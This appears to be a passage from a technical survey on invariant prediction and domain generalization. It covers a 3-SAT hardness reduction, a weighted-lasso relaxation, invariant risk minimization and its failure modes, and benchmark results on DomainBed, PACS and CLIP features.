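The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with k clauses into a regression problem with d = 7k + 1 variables. There are eight ways to set the three terms of a clause to true or false, and seven of them satisfy it. Each of these seven choices becomes one variable, and there is one extra variable. The two environments are as follows:

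- In environment 1, the variables are uncorrelated with variance 1, and each has covariance 1 with Y. Least squares on any set therefore gives every member a coefficient of 1, so an invariant set must have coefficients of 1 in environment 2 as well.
- In environment 2, every variable has variance 5d. Two choices have covariance 1 if they conflict and 0 otherwise. Choices conflict if they belong to the same clause or make the same logical variable both true and false. The extra variable has covariance 1/2 with every choice.
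- Also in environment 2, each choice has covariance 5d + 1/2 with Y, and the extra variable has covariance 5d + k/2 with Y.

For all coefficients to equal 1, each member's covariances with the whole set, including its own variance, must add up to its covariance with Y. For a choice, this sum is 5d plus the number of conflicts, plus 1/2 if the set contains the extra variable. It equals the required 5d + 1/2 only if the extra variable is present and there are no conflicts. For the extra variable, the sum is 5d plus half the number of choices, so the set must contain exactly k choices to match its covariance with Y. An invariant set therefore contains one satisfying choice for each clause, with no contradictions between them, and these choices give a solution of the formula.

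Each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one invariant set, so the problem stays hard even when at most one invariant set exists, although the proof of this uses a randomized reduction. The problem also stays hard if the whole distribution of Y given the set must be invariant, or if each variable is correlated with only a few others.

### Why approximate answers are hard too

Sparse regression, which looks for a few useful variables in a single environment, is also NP-hard in its exact form. But the lasso, a standard convex method that penalizes the absolute sizes of the coefficients, predicts well without finding the right variables. Its prediction error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

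Allowing approximate predictions does not make invariant prediction tractable in general. In the construction above, the correct coefficients are all 0 or 1, so rounding an estimate that is within 1/2 of each coefficient reveals the invariant set. An algorithm whose predictions came within a relative squared error of 1/(20d) of an invariant predictor would therefore solve 3-SAT. For a formula with 100 clauses, d is 701 and this threshold is about 0.00007, which is a demanding target. A refined construction raises the threshold to about d^(−c) for any fixed c > 0. For c = 0.1 and d = 701, that is about 0.5, ignoring constants.

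More data cannot help, because the learner already has the exact covariances. But Gu and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm could always reach some fixed error that does not depend on d.

### A relaxation with two settings

For easier instances, Gu and colleagues propose a method that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{e}\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^{e}-\beta\cdot X^{e})^2\big]\;+\;\gamma\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_k(j)\,|\beta_j|$$

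where m is the number of environments. The weight w_k(j) measures how unstable variable j is. To compute it, the method considers every set of at most k variables that includes j, measures how much the set's best linear prediction varies between environments, and takes the smallest value. A variable that belongs to some small invariant set gets a weight of 0.

The setting k controls the amount of computation. With 100 variables, there are 5,050 sets to check for k = 2 and 166,750 for k = 3, compared with about 10³⁰ subsets in total. The remaining problem is a lasso with unequal penalties, which is convex.

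The setting γ moves the solution between the most predictive model and the invariant one. In the first example, k = 1 gives weights of 0 for X₁ and 1/6 for X₂, with these results:

| γ | Coefficient of X₁ | Coefficient of X₂ | Training error | Error if X₂ = −Y/2 plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 3.39 |
| 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 1.82 |
| 3.5 or more | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

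Each intermediate solution also solves a DRO problem, maximizing the worst-case explained variance over distributions in which the covariance of variable j with Y may change by up to γ·w_k(j). So the observed environments determine the shape of the uncertainty set, which allows no change in the covariance with Y for variables that looked stable.

For large enough γ, the method recovers β\* exactly if the EILLS condition holds and every variable in S\* belongs to some invariant set of at most k variables. The second condition always holds when k is at least the size of S\*. It also holds for smaller k if the invariant variables form groups of at most k and variables in different groups are uncorrelated. It can fail for k = 1 when Y = X₁ + X₂ + ε and the correlation between the two causes is 0 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ alone then gives a coefficient of 1 in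 the first environment and 1.5 in the second, so the method penalizes a genuine cause when k = 1, but it finds both causes when k = 2.

Gu and colleagues tested the method with k = 2 on stock returns. They predicted the daily returns of two property companies from other large companies' returns on the same day and all the companies' returns the day before. They trained on two 100-day periods, used a later period to choose the settings, and scored each method by its worst result in four further periods. Their method explained 13% of the variance for one company and 5% for the other. Most competing methods did worse than always predicting zero. On four climate variables, their method improved only slightly on the best competing method, with about 3% lower error in 2020, the only test year.

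### Typical instances

As with verifying neural networks, algorithms can perform well on typical problems even though the worst case is hard. Zhang and colleagues use branch and bound, with a convex relaxation that discards many subsets at once. If the search stops early, it returns a certified gap between the best solution found and the true optimum. Under their assumptions, the squared error in β grows by at most an amount proportional to this gap. The certificate covers only the optimization, so it does not guarantee that the relation will hold in a new environment.

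The exact search still slows down quickly as variables are added. A simple heuristic that adds or removes one variable at a time was much faster and about equally accurate. With fewer than 50 variables, it was the fastest of the methods compared. The comparison used simulated linear data from ten environments that differed strongly, which favors any invariant method.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that even randomly generated instances can be hard. They construct problems with a single invariant direction. Exhaustive search can find this direction from a modest number of samples, but a fast algorithm that did the same would violate a hardness assumption. This supports their claim only weakly, because they tailor the assumption to the proof and do not derive it from better-known ones. In their small simulations with 20 features,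 the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search.

The results on the environments are more useful in practice. In one linear model, the number of samples needed grows as the inverse square of how differently the environments shift the spurious features, so halving that difference quadruples the number required. If the environments all shift the spurious features in the same way, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. Data from a few very different hospitals can therefore be more informative than data from many similar ones.

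### Invariant risk minimization

The inputs of a deep network are pixels or words, so there is no short list of meaningful variables to choose from. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to learn suitable features. As *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) states the goal, the network should compute features for which one final classifier is optimal in every environment at once. That constraint is too difficult to enforce directly, so the practical version, as *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) presents it, adds a penalty to the loss R_e of each environment:

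$$\min_{h}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R_e(h)+\alpha\Big(\tfrac{d}{dt}R_e(t\cdot h)\Big|_{t=1}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here h is the whole network and t multiplies its output. If the derivative is zero, slightly rescaling the output would not reduce the loss in that environment. The penalty takes little extra computation, and gradient descent can minimize the sum, although the problem is not convex.

The penalty checks only one number per environment, which may not be enough. In the linear example with X₁ and X₂, the only predictors with zero penalty are X₁ and the constant 0, so IRM works. It fails if we add a second effect of Y, X₃, which is 2Y/3 plus noise in environment 1 and Y/4 plus noise in environment 2, again with variance 1. The predictor 0.43X₁ + 0.75X₂ + 0.30X₃ then also has zero penalty, up to rounding. Its average error is 0.43, compared with 1 for X₁, so its IRM objective is lower than that of X₁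 however large α is. The relaxation of Gu and colleagues still recovers X₁ here with k = 1.

More environments would remove this solution, but flexible networks can still fail in another way. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that matches the best invariant one on nearly all training data, so its penalty is almost zero. On inputs far from the training data, it behaves like the ERM solution, so it relies on the spurious features in the environments where they are most likely to be misleading.

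IRM can still help in practice. Zhou and colleagues compared it with ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of portraits in which hair color is correlated with gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Spurious correlation in training | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | strong | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| CelebA | weak | 89 | 90 | 91 |
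| Waterbirds | strong | 68 | 74 | 79 |
| Waterbirds | weak | 84 | 86 | 87 |

IRM beat ERM in all four cases, but group DRO did better still. Weakening the correlation in the training data improved ERM's results more than switching to IRM or group DRO did.

### Benchmarks and pretrained models

Larger comparisons were less favorable. Domain generalization is the task of training on several domains, such as photographs and paintings, and predicting in a domain not used for training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite that tunes every algorithm in the same way, and found that no algorithm beat ERM by a significant margin. Zhou and colleagues cite similarly mixed results from WILDS, a 2021 collection of real-world shifts. In 2023, *ERM++* reported that ERM with more careful tuning outperformed all the recent specialized methods on DomainBed.

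Part of the difficulty is choosing the penalty strength without data from the test domain. On DomainBed, validation data from the training domains gave better choices than holding out one domain at a time. But validating on the training domains works against invariance. In the linear example, it would always choose γ = 0, because the spurious variable lowers the error in both training environments.

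Most current work starts from large pretrained vision models, and *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) describes CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, as among the most widely used. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear classifiers on features from such models and tested them on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. It compared ERM on the pooled domains with a method that also gives the classifier information about the domain. Average accuracy in percent was:

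| Pretrained model | Pooled ERM | With domain information |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 87.63 | 89.04 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 96.70 | 96.79 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98.59 | 98.59 |

The choice of pretrained model mattered far more than the training method, whose advantage disappeared with the strongest features. The second method uses differences between domains instead of discarding them, so this is not a direct test of invariance. But pooled ERM already reaches 98.59% on PACS, so an invariant method has almost no room to improve on it.

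These scores may also overstate how well the models handle new domains. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated and that CLIP does well on them without further training, possibly because its pretraining data included similar images. A classifier trained without sketches may still use features from a model that was pretrained on them. The paper therefore fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests it on a wider range of datasets with larger visual shifts and different classes. As of May 2026, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* still cited the DomainBed result as its reason for running a similar check on models that combine several kinds of input.
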